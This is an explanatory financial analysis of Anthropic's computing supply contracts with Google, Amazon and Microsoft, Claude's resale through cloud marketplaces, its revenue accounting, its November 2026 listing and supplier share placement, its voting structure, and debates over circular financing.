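Amazon also invested $15 billion in OpenAI in early 2026 and promised another $35 billion if certain conditions are met. The $50 billion total exceeds the $33 billion it has invested in or offered to Anthropic. OpenAI also expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years.

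### The supply contracts

Anthropic's purchases from the two companies are much larger than their investments. Both contracts have a minimum commitment, with a true-up for any shortfall.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum commitment | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Supplier's total investment, including the listing | About $33 billion | About $18 billion |
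| Minimum for each dollar invested | $3.70 | $6.10 |

The figures for the commitments and yearly averages come from Sean, who also found that Amazon's minimum was about 19% of its cloud division's backlog at the end of September 2026. Even Amazon's contract is worth more per year than Microsoft's, which averages $6.7 billion.

These minimums would pay for only a small part of the capacity the companies announced. Anthropic agreed to pay $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt of Nvidia systems in Norway. At that price, Amazon's minimum of $11.0 billion a year would rent less than one gigawatt, and Google's $16.5 billion would rent about 1.3. Amazon's and Google's own chips are probably cheaper, but not by enough to get five gigawatts for that money. Anthropic would have to spend several times the minimums to use all the announced capacity, but it can buy much less if demand for Claude disappoints.

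Sean reports that Anthropic plans to buy more TPU capacity from Google for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and that it left this purchase out of its table of obligations.

Besides delivering on time, Amazon has to meet contract terms on the performance of its chips, according to its quarterly report. Amazon didn't disclose the details, but such terms would make sense for Anthropic, which has committed to Amazon's chips for ten years, including some that Amazon hasn't built yet.

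### What "primary" has meant in practice

Anthropic described Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner", which was fair at the end of 2025, when Trainium chips made up roughly half of Anthropic's capacity. According to Amazon, Project Rainier was the largest AI computing cluster in the world when it opened.

The label also describes a close engineering relationship. Anthropic's engineers speak almost daily with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium. They discuss everything from small improvements in Claude's software to the basic design of future chips. Annapurna uses what it learns from training Claude to decide what to build next. Nvidia's engineering partnership with Anthropic has a similar aim, but Amazon's was well established when Nvidia's began.

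Bishop (2026) reported in *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?* that more of the spending in Anthropic's computing deals was going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon, so the label doesn't mean that Amazon gets the most money. Google's part probably includes chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years.

The comparison with SpaceX is weaker evidence because Anthropic can cancel most of that deal. But Google's minimum is larger than Amazon's, both in total and per year, so Amazon's position has weakened even counting only firm commitments.

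By April 2026, Anthropic had narrowed its description of Amazon to "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Under that wording, Anthropic could do most of its important training on Amazon and still spend more with other providers on running its models for customers. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of training by supplier, so outsiders can't check the claim.

### Competition reviews

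In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic and decided not to open a full merger investigation into either. In September it found that Amazon's partnership fell outside UK merger law because Anthropic's UK sales and its combined market share with Amazon were too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

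These decisions settled only whether the CMA had the power to investigate, so they leave open whether the investments harmed competition. They also predate most of the investment. Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that the CMA would probably no longer reject a case on the grounds that the company's sales were too small.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry in January 2024 and ordered Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff warned in a report that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

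Anthropic's prospectus, according to Lichtenberg, lists the risk that cloud providers will use what they learn about its operations to compete with it, or will favour rivals "in which they have invested". Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Google's stake also came up in a case about its monopoly in online search. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025.

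The FTC's inquiry covered Microsoft because of its partnership with OpenAI, and ended ten months before Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest in Anthropic. There appears to be no public review of either company's Anthropic stake, though authorities can examine a deal without announcing it. Both stakes are much smaller than Amazon's or Google's, so a regulator would find it harder to argue that they give Microsoft or Nvidia influence over Anthropic. Nvidia also supplies chips to Anthropic and many of its competitors, which could raise concerns about who gets scarce chips first, whatever the size of its stake.

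## Claude on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic and also sell Claude to their own customers. These arrangements are separate, though people describe both as Claude being "on" a cloud. A cloud company hosts Claude if the model runs in its data centres, and resells Claude if customers can buy access through its service, wherever the model runs. In early 2026, for example, Azure customers were buying Claude models that didn't run on Azure. Anthropic could also train a model on Azure that no Azure customer ever used.

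### Resale on Azure came before hosting

Under the November 2025 agreement, Anthropic would buy Azure capacity and Microsoft's customers would get Claude through Foundry. Sales through Foundry began first, as a trial. An early edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide for developers, describes this trial as "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure", with the models running on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so some of that infrastructure was probably in Amazon's or Google's data centres. Businesses that paid Microsoft for Claude may therefore have been using a competitor's computers.

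The order of events was:

- **By 2024:** Amazon and Google both sell Claude, through Bedrock and Vertex AI. GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, adds Claude to its Copilot.
- **September 2025:** Microsoft adds Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio.
- **November 2025:** Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announce their agreement, including sales through Foundry.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic raises its Series G round.
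- **June 2026:** Claude becomes generally available in Foundry, and customers can choose to have it run on Azure.

When Anthropic announced the February round, it listed all three clouds as places where customers could already buy Claude. It said the money would help pay for more infrastructure.

### How a business buys Claude on each cloud

On Bedrock, Amazon runs Claude on its own servers and bills the customer. Amazon has long told customers in its documentation that the companies whose models it sells can't see their prompts or the answers. Vertex AI works in much the same way, with Google running the servers and billing the customer.

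Foundry is different because Anthropic still operates the model, even when it runs in Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic is also the data processor, meaning the company that handles the insurer's data on its behalf. Microsoft provides the login, the network controls and the bill. The insurer has to choose between two versions, which the November 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* compares:

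| | Hosted on Azure | Hosted on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where Claude runs | Azure data centres | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Who operates it | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Models on offer | 7 of the 18 in Foundry | All 18 |
| Fable and Mythos, the most capable models | No | Yes |
| Option to keep processing in the US | Yes | No |
| Running code and storing files | No | Yes |

A year after the agreement, Azure customers who wanted Anthropic's best model still had to send their data outside Azure. The gap had narrowed since June, when Anthropic's announcement *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* listed only two models running on Azure, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said it aimed over time to offer the same models and features whether Claude ran on Azure or outside it.

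Some features are missing from both. For example, Foundry customers can't use Anthropic's batch service, which takes many requests at once and returns the answers later, or Managed Agents, its service for running longer automated tasks.

A European insurer may care more about where its data is processed than about features. Foundry can keep Claude's processing within the United States but has no such option for Europe. InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who worked with a big Dutch bank and said the bank "does not allow the use of Anthropic models through Foundry" for this reason. This is one anonymous account, but banks and insurers often have strict rules about where their data goes.

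InfoQ also found that text flagged by automatic safety checks could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's staff, even in the Azure-hosted version. But according to Anthropic's November guide, flagged text stays in storage on Azure, and only operational data, such as safety scores and billing records, goes to Anthropic's systems. Either Anthropic changed the arrangement after InfoQ's July article, or the earlier documentation was less precise.

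### Why customers buy through a cloud

Microsoft argues that most companies' AI projects stall because of procurement, governance, networking and data. It sells services to address these problems, so it has an interest in stressing them, but the argument is plausible. The insurer has already checked Microsoft's security and agreed a contract, and would have to repeat both steps to buy from Anthropic directly.

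Buying Claude through Microsoft can also save a customer money. Large customers often promise Microsoft a minimum amount of Azure spending, and Anthropic says on its product page that Claude purchases count towards it. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $10 million but expects to need only $9 million of other Azure services. It can use $1 million of Claude without increasing its total bill. If it bought the same amount directly from Anthropic, it would pay $11 million in all.

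Microsoft gives many start-ups free Azure credit, but according to Policht (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, they usually can't spend it on Claude because Microsoft treats Claude as another company's product. A start-up's credit card can therefore be charged for Claude even when the company has plenty of unused credit.

### How Anthropic and the clouds share the money

Anthropic pays the cloud companies a fee for the sales they bring in. Reuters estimates that customers bought about $2.16 billion of Claude through Amazon and Google in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report on a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. Reuters puts Anthropic's payments to the two companies at about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. If the insurer spends $100,000 at that average rate, Anthropic keeps about $84,000 before its own costs.

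The fee could differ between Amazon and Google, or between large and small customers. Microsoft's fee isn't part of the estimate.

These sales have grown with the rest of Anthropic's business, and at first much faster. The table combines the shares that 龙 and EconoTimes report with the annual revenue in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Amount sold through clouds |
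|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | About $2.16 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives the 48% figure for January to September. The period is more likely the first half of the year, because the version of the prospectus that both articles cover reported revenue only up to June.

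The share barely changed after Foundry began offering Claude alongside Amazon's and Google's services. That is weak evidence about Foundry's success, since Claude was in its trial stage there until the last days of June. But Anthropic's rapid growth in early 2026 clearly didn't depend on Azure customers, because direct sales and sales through Amazon and Google were already growing fast.

If the average fee was still about 16% in the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid the cloud companies roughly $1.3 billion for selling Claude. That is consistent with the $3.17 billion it spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in those months, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, about seven times the estimated fee. The cloud companies probably earn much more from renting computers to Anthropic than from selling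 Claude.

### The dispute over gross revenue

When the insurer spends $100,000 through a cloud, Anthropic records the full amount as revenue and lists the cloud's $16,000 share as a sales cost. A company that recorded only its own share would report $84,000 for the same sale. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic's method makes its figures hard to compare with those of other software companies.

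OpenAI told its investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June 2026 Reuters report that 龙 cites. Anthropic replied that it was following accounting rules. It said it is the main seller in these deals because it sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service.

OpenAI's figure is about right for a full year at the mid-2026 pace. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $47 billion in May. If 48% of that came through clouds and the fee was 16%, the fees would be about $3.6 billion a year, or about 8% of revenue. Subtracting them from revenue would make Anthropic look slightly smaller without changing the overall picture of its growth, and its profit or loss would be the same under either method.

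### Claude in Microsoft's Copilot products

Microsoft also buys Claude for its own products, starting with GitHub Copilot. GitHub began adding Claude in 2024 and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet available to all Copilot users, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, followed in September 2025, along with Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own AI assistants.

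Neither company has disclosed what Microsoft pays for Claude. Anthropic's draft prospectus mentions two unnamed customers that each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million each. QbitAI cites an earlier report by The Information that some investors believed the top two customers were GitHub Copilot and Cursor, another coding tool. If those investors were right, Microsoft spent more than half a billion dollars on Claude in 2025 for GitHub alone.

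That is still a guess, but the 2026 figures give a rough upper limit. According to McEachran, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue that year. Ten per cent of first-half revenue is about $1.6 billion, so Microsoft probably paid less than that for Claude from January to June, assuming Anthropic counts GitHub and the rest of Microsoft as one customer.

Claude made Microsoft's products less dependent on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI raised its prices or fell behind on some task, Microsoft could move work to Claude. GitHub Copilot also offers Google's Gemini, so programmers can choose among three companies' models. Microsoft didn't disclose in its announcements about Claude how often Copilot uses each one, so the practical effect is unclear. Financially, Microsoft still depended far more on OpenAI than on Anthropic, because of its stake in OpenAI and OpenAI's much larger Azure order.

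Microsoft is an unreliable customer for Anthropic because programmers can switch from Claude to a competitor inside GitHub Copilot without changing their software or contract. QbitAI makes this point about Cursor as well, because Cursor also sells several companies' models.

### "The only frontier model" on all three clouds

In November 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia wrote that their partnership would make Claude "the only frontier model available on all three" of the most prominent clouds. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude "remains" the only one.

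Both versions of the claim were fair, but only because they were limited to "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. Businesses could already use Meta's Llama models on all three clouds, and OpenAI had released less capable models that anyone could download and run. But OpenAI's best models were available to cloud customers only through Azure, under its contract with Microsoft, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft sold Google's Gemini.

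The claim was true only of resale, however. In February, Foundry customers could buy Claude, but their requests still went to Anthropic's infrastructure. The Claude sold to Azure customers didn't run on Azure until June.

By late May, Anthropic had changed "only" to "first". In its Series H announcement, which GIC also published, it called Claude "the first frontier model available on all three" clouds. The change suggests Anthropic was not confident that Claude was still the only one, or would be for long. OpenAI was the most likely competitor, since Amazon had recently invested in it and expanded their cloud contract.

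The new wording doesn't prove that OpenAI had matched Claude's availability on all three clouds. To do that, OpenAI would also have needed to sell its best models through Google Cloud, a direct competitor. Anthropic may have chosen "first" simply because it will remain true whatever OpenAI and Google do. But the February statement is no longer a safe description of the market in late 2026.

### What Anthropic gains and what it gives up

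The clearest gain for Anthropic from selling through the three clouds is access to more customers. Anthropic argued in its draft prospectus that the clouds' sales forces help it find customers on a scale that no single organisation could easily match. Cloud sales grew from $5 million to $7.8 billion, which supports this, but some of those customers would have bought Claude directly if they had to.

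By a rough calculation, Anthropic comes out ahead after paying the clouds' fee if more than about 36% of its cloud sales are ones it wouldn't otherwise have made. This assumes that computing takes $55 of every $100 in sales, its average share of revenue in the first half of 2026. After computing and the $16 fee, Anthropic has $29 left from each $100 of these extra sales. If the customer would have bought directly, Anthropic loses $16 that it could have kept. The true threshold is probably lower, because the $55 includes the cost of training new models, which doesn't rise with each sale. The fee is probably worth paying, given how much easier it is for large companies to buy through a cloud.

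The effect on bargaining power is less clear. If Amazon demanded a higher fee, Anthropic could encourage customers to buy through Google or Microsoft, or directly. But an insurer that has promised to spend millions with Amazon may not want to move. Anthropic also has to wait for its money when a cloud collects the payments. 龙 reports that at the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay much of Anthropic's income, even from customers that have contracts directly with Anthropic.

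Anthropic also says its range of clouds and chips gives customers "greater resilience." If Bedrock fails, businesses on Vertex AI can probably keep working. The insurer benefits only if it has already set up both services and tested its software on each. That takes work because the services differ. For example, a program that relies on code execution would fail on the Azure-hosted version. A second cloud also can't protect the insurer from a fault in Claude. Foundry retires old models on the same schedule as Anthropic's own service.

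Anthropic has to do extra engineering for every platform. The early Foundry guide, for instance, lists five programming languages that worked with the service and two, Go and Ruby, that didn't yet. Small gaps like these accumulate when Anthropic releases new models every few months, and customers of the slower platforms have to wait.

The largest risk is that all three sellers also compete with Anthropic. Google develops Gemini, Amazon has its own models, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in the same catalogue as Claude. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how hard they promote Claude and how much computing capacity they give Anthropic. According to Franzen, Anthropic has already asked for more capacity than they would supply.

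A cloud company can also influence which model a customer uses. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes a "model router" in Foundry that sends each request to the most suitable Claude model, which Microsoft says can cut costs by up to 50%. The insurer saves money, but Anthropic earns less from the same number of requests. A router that could also choose a competitor's model would be a greater threat, because Anthropic could lose the sale without the customer deciding to leave.

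## The stakes at the November 2026 stock market listing

Before the listing, Microsoft and Nvidia held preferred stock in Anthropic. The September split turned each Series G share into ten. At the listing, Microsoft's and Nvidia's preferred stock, like Amazon's, presumably converted into Class N common stock, ending their right to be repaid first. Both companies also bought more shares alongside the public offering.

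### How the two companies valued their private shares

Nvidia and Microsoft carry private stakes at cost until comparable shares trade at a new price in an orderly transaction. In its annual report, Nvidia calls this rule the measurement alternative. Under the rule, a company must also lower the recorded figure if the stake is impaired, meaning its value has fallen below that figure.

Suppose an investor bought $100 million of Series G stock in February 2026. It would have kept the stake on its books at $100 million through April, although Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than doubled and other investors reportedly offered to buy at more than twice the valuation. Those offers weren't transactions, and Amazon and Google, which did buy shares that spring, paid the Series G price. In May, the Series H investors paid 2.27 times that price. If the investor judged the two kinds of share similar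 enough, it would have raised the recorded value of its stake to $227 million and added $127 million to that quarter's profit.

The rule therefore produces gains in sudden jumps, which depend on the dates of funding rounds more than on how the business is doing.

### Microsoft's $3.2 billion gain

Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the quarter from April to June 2026. According to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually*, the gain contributed 33 cents of the quarter's $4.81 in earnings per share, or about 7%. The 33 cents must be an after-tax figure, because Microsoft's profit of $35.8 billion at $4.81 a share implies about 7.4 billion shares, and 33 cents on each comes to about $2.5 billion. The remaining $0.7 billion would be tax.

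SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) gives a lower figure of 27 cents, but this covers all of the quarter's unusual items together. Microsoft reported adjusted earnings of $4.74 a share, while analysts had expected $4.24. More than half of that 50-cent difference came from the unusual items, mostly Anthropic, and not from sales of software or cloud computing.

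Any further gain in the quarter to September was probably small, because Anthropic's next widely available share price after Series H came at the listing in November, in Microsoft's October-to-December quarter. A private sale of similar shares over the summer could have triggered an adjustment, but there is no sign of a large one.

Amazon's convertible notes fall under a different rule, so Amazon estimates their current value every quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that, before the listing, Amazon valued its notes at about $79.44 for each share they convert into, while Anthropic valued them at about $70.91. Both figures were well above the split-adjusted Series H price of $58.90. Microsoft's Anthropic shares could therefore have been worth much more in September than its accounts showed.

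### What Nvidia's filings show

Nvidia doesn't report a separate gain on Anthropic. It reports all its private holdings as one total, which grew from $22.3 billion at the end of January 2026 to $42.3 billion at the end of April. Most of the increase came from new purchases, and $2.6 billion came from unrealised gains, according to Nvidia's quarterly report.

The April report helps narrow down how much Nvidia invested in Series G. Nvidia's total gain of $9.1 billion on private holdings in July suggested that it had paid at most $7.1 billion at the February price. But $5.3 billion of that gain had already appeared by April, before Series H, when Anthropic's shares had not yet risen above the Series G price. That $5.3 billion almost certainly came from other companies, which would lower the maximum Nvidia could have paid.

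Some of those companies then went public, which is the main reason Nvidia moved $12.3 billion of holdings out of the private category in the quarter to July. The move also removed the gains on those holdings from the total. If none of the earlier $5.3 billion was removed, Anthropic could account for at most $3.8 billion of the July figure, which would mean a February purchase of about $3.0 billion or less. If all of it was removed, the old limit of $7.1 billion still applies. The true limit is probably between the two.

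### Why the gains are not cash

Microsoft's $3.2 billion gain came from revaluing Anthropic shares it already owned. It would receive money only if it sold some of them, and by then the price could be higher or lower.

Nvidia's cash flow statement shows the difference. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia made a profit of $120.1 billion, including $8.9 billion of gains on shares in other companies. It subtracted those gains when it calculated how much cash its operations had produced. However, it had already paid cash for the shares.

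The listing makes these gains easier to turn into cash but less stable. Under US accounting rules, a company generally revalues listed shares every quarter at the market price. Class N stock isn't traded, but because it generally converts to Class A on sale, the Class A price is the obvious guide to its value. If Microsoft owns about 109 million shares, a $10 fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce Microsoft's pre-tax profit by about $1.1 billion, even if Anthropic's business and the Azure contract were doing well.

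### The $26 billion sale to seven companies

On 20 November 2026, the day the public offering closed, Anthropic also sold about 313 million Class N shares to seven companies for $26.0 billion. This was a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. All seven paid the public price of $83, as Anthropic announced. The individual amounts come from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the final prospectus:

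| Buyer | Amount | Shares | Disclosed link to an earlier investment commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Yes, an option in its 2026 financing agreement |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | None |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | Yes, part of a commitment of up to $5 billion |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | None |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | None |
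| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | None |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | None |

"Suppliers" is a slightly loose term for all seven companies. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), five sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, while Micron and TSMC make memory and chips for the whole industry.

If either Microsoft or Nvidia had failed to pay, the other would not have had to cover its purchase. The placement depended on the public offering, but Anthropic could have completed the offering without the placement. Anthropic paid the banks about 56 cents a share on the stock it sold to the public and nothing on the placement, which saved it about $176 million on the 313 million shares placed.

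The buyers got no discount on the share price for being suppliers. They got more freedom to sell than many investors have after a listing, because they signed no lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. But the shares are restricted securities, so securities law limits how soon the holders can resell them to the public.

### New money or the 2025 pledge?

Microsoft's and Nvidia's purchases were probably new money, separate from the November 2025 pledge. The evidence is much stronger for Nvidia than for Microsoft.

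Anthropic disclosed how Google's and AMD's purchases related to their earlier commitments. AMD's $2.5 billion counts "on a dollar-for-dollar basis" towards what it had agreed to invest as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Google's $10 billion likewise reduced the financing Anthropic could request later. So $12.5 billion of the placement was money the two companies had already offered conditionally, and Anthropic received it sooner. Neither Zinner nor Cape Fear Advisors reports a similar statement about the other $13.5 billion, which includes all of Nvidia's and Microsoft's money. If those purchases had also fulfilled an earlier commitment, Anthropic would have had good reason to disclose it in the same place.

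At least some of Nvidia's $10 billion purchase in November must have been new investment rather than payment of its 2025 pledge. That pledge was for up to $10 billion, and Nvidia had already paid part of it in Series G, so a further $10 billion takes its total investment above the ceiling. Nvidia was also in talks in September to buy more Anthropic stock, which it wouldn't have needed to negotiate from scratch if it were only paying an instalment of the pledge. Cape Fear Advisors connects the $10 billion to the pledge, but says this link is its own inference.

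Microsoft's June gain suggests that it paid only about half of its pledge in February. If so, its $1 billion purchase is small enough to be part of the unpaid half, but nothing in the published terms links the purchase to the pledge.

Nvidia reported $20 billion of investment commitments in mid-November, down from $25 billion in July, but didn't disclose whether they included the Anthropic purchase, so the figures don't settle the matter either.

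### What Microsoft and Nvidia own

Anthropic had about 13.37 billion shares outstanding after the listing, including the extra shares the banks sold under their option. At $83 each, these were worth about $1.11 trillion. The $1.5 trillion valuation in the headlines is based on 18.1 billion shares, which includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later.

The estimates below use the count of 13.37 billion shares. The final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, down from 14.7% and 13.7% in an earlier version. The banks' extra shares lower both stakes a little further.

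| Holder | Estimated shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1,936 million | 14.5% | $161 billion |
| Google | 1,775 million | 13.3% | $147 billion |
| Nvidia | More than 120 million, up to about 506 million | 0.9% to 3.8% | $10 billion to $42 billion |
| Microsoft | 109 million to 205 million | 0.8% to 1.5% | $9 billion to $17 billion |

The figures for Amazon and Google are totals that Anthropic disclosed. They exclude the shares Amazon can still get from its notes. The ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft depend on how much of the pledge each company paid and at what price per share. They assume that neither company has sold any shares or bought any outside the pledge and the placement.

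For Microsoft, the low figure comes from its June gain:

- gain on each Series G share: $58.90 − $25.91 = $32.99
- shares behind the gain: $3.2 billion ÷ $32.99 ≈ 97 million
- with the placement: 97 million + 12 million = 109 million

The high figure assumes that Microsoft paid its full $5 billion at the Series G price, which would have bought 193 million shares, and that it valued them conservatively in June. If Nvidia also paid its full $10 billion at that price, it would have bought 386 million shares, in addition to the 120 million from the placement. Nvidia's recorded gains make that unlikely, and its stake is more realistically about 3% at most.

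Cape Fear Advisors gives a figure of 0.91% for Nvidia, which understates Nvidia's total stake because it counts only the placement shares. The same is true of Microsoft, whose 12 million placement shares are about 0.09% of Anthropic.

Microsoft and Nvidia almost certainly each own less than 5% of Anthropic, the level above which a US prospectus normally lists an investor's total holding. Five per cent would be about 668 million shares. To own that many, Nvidia would have needed to buy about 548 million before the listing, which would have cost $14.2 billion even at the Series G price. Holdings below 5% would explain why the two companies' exact stakes are unknown while Amazon's and Google's are public.

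The stakes are small, but the early shares have risen in value. At the offer price, the $2.5 billion that Microsoft probably invested in February was worth about $8 billion nine months later. According to Zinner, Anthropic's stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, Nvidia had a paper gain of about $0.7 billion on the $10 billion of shares it had just bought in the placement.

### Who controls Anthropic

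Owning shares in Anthropic gives Microsoft and Nvidia a claim on its profits but almost no say in its decisions. The company's several classes of stock separate the two, as Anthropic explains in its amended prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
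| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The legal exception for Class N is narrow. Delaware law, for example, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on charter changes that would harm their class in particular. Microsoft and Nvidia could use such a vote to protect the terms of their own shares, but not to choose a chief executive or stop Anthropic from buying more of Google's chips.

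Anthropic's board has seven directors. Three are elected in the general vote, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill those seats even if every public investor votes against them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally chooses the other four, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Existing trustees appoint new ones. A supplier therefore can't gain control of the board by buying more Class A or Class N stock.

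If Nvidia sells Class N shares to an outside investor, the buyer generally gets votes. This would slightly dilute the votes of other public shareholders, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

Microsoft and Nvidia's investment in Anthropic came without votes, and Lichtenberg compares it to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which also came without them. Amazon and Google have no votes either, despite owning nearly 28% of Anthropic between them.

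### The leverage in the supply contracts

Microsoft's influence over Anthropic comes mainly from being its supplier. Microsoft's placement shares cost $1 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $47.2 billion on Azure. If Microsoft sold all its stock, Anthropic would still depend on it for Azure capacity.

Microsoft also has to decide who gets its chips. According to SiliconANGLE, Nadella told analysts in July 2026 that the company was balancing the needs of Azure customers, its own AI researchers and products such as Copilot, and that chips given to researchers were not available to cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, and Microsoft could put pressure on it by giving other uses priority when Anthropic asks for more capacity than its contract guarantees.

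Sales also give the cloud companies leverage, because they choose how hard to promote Claude. The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Microsoft's share is unknown but probably the smallest.

Nvidia's leverage is less direct because it mostly sells to the companies that rent capacity to Anthropic. It reported supply constraints in the summer of 2026, so its choice of which cloud company to supply first could affect when Anthropic gets new capacity. Nvidia can secure more through a contract than through non-voting shares. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments for a data centre campus in Ohio. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited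 exceptions. Nvidia's Anthropic shares give it no such right, and Anthropic remains free to run Claude on TPUs, Trainium or AMD's chips.

Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, including some over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that the suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

Microsoft's and Nvidia's leverage over Anthropic also has limits. Microsoft has to deliver the promised capacity on time or risk losing part of the contract, and it needs Claude for its own products. Nvidia wants Anthropic to use more of its chips, and would have less to offer if its supply became unreliable. By its own estimate, Anthropic had about $117 billion in new money after the listing, which it could use to pay other suppliers. That improves its bargaining position only to the extent that those suppliers have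 capacity to sell.

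## Are suppliers financing their own sales?

Critics of the November 2025 deal accuse Microsoft and Nvidia of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Steve Kovach, a technology correspondent at CNBC, described the loop in a post quoted in *Tech giants pour billions into Anthropic as circular AI investments roll on*: "Anthropic will pay Microsoft to pay Nvidia so Microsoft and Nvidia can pay Anthropic." The newsletter ARPU called it "vendor financing disguised as venture capital". (In vendor financing, a supplier lends customers the money to buy its products.)

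In the strongest version of the charge, Microsoft and Nvidia give Anthropic money that helps it sign a larger computing contract than it could otherwise afford. Microsoft adds the contract to its backlog immediately and records sales as it delivers the capacity, while Nvidia sells the chips. With more capacity, Anthropic sells more and becomes more valuable, so both investors record gains on their Anthropic shares. Stock market investors may take the rising sales, backlog and gains as separate signs of strong demand, although all three depend partly on the suppliers' own money.

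The economist Dean Baker (2026) extends the argument to Amazon and Google in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*. He argues that their investments also helped Anthropic indirectly, because money from such large companies made other investors more willing to contribute. He adds that about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rising value of its Anthropic holdings. Without investment gains, Amazon's share price would be close to 40 times its earnings instead of 21. The effect on Microsoft was much smaller, with its Anthropic gain making up about 7% of one quarter's earnings per share.

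Global Finance's *The Circle Game* lists the Anthropic deal among circular deals and cites a comparison between Nvidia's support for its customers and the practices of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The comparison is weak here because Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments publicly. Nvidia also told shareholders in its annual report that it had invested in AI developers that buy its products, and that its revenue could fall if customers lacked capital. But a circular deal can mislead investors about demand even when it is fully disclosed.

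### Following the money

Suppose Microsoft invests $100 in Anthropic, Anthropic spends all of it on Azure, and the capacity costs Microsoft $60 to provide. Microsoft records $100 of revenue and $40 of profit. It has spent $60 in cash overall and owns shares it bought for $100, so it has in effect traded computing for shares.

If the shares are worth $100, Microsoft has made $40 overall. If they turn out to be worth $30, it has lost $30 overall, because the $70 loss on the shares outweighs the $40 profit its cloud business reported. The share loss would appear later than the profit, in a separate part of the accounts that many investors ignore.

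In the actual deal, Microsoft's investment covers much less of the bill:

| Investment, if paid in full | Spending it could support | Part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's $5 billion pledge | The $30 billion Azure purchase announced in 2025 | 17% |
| Microsoft's $5 billion pledge | The $44.9 billion Azure minimum | 11% |
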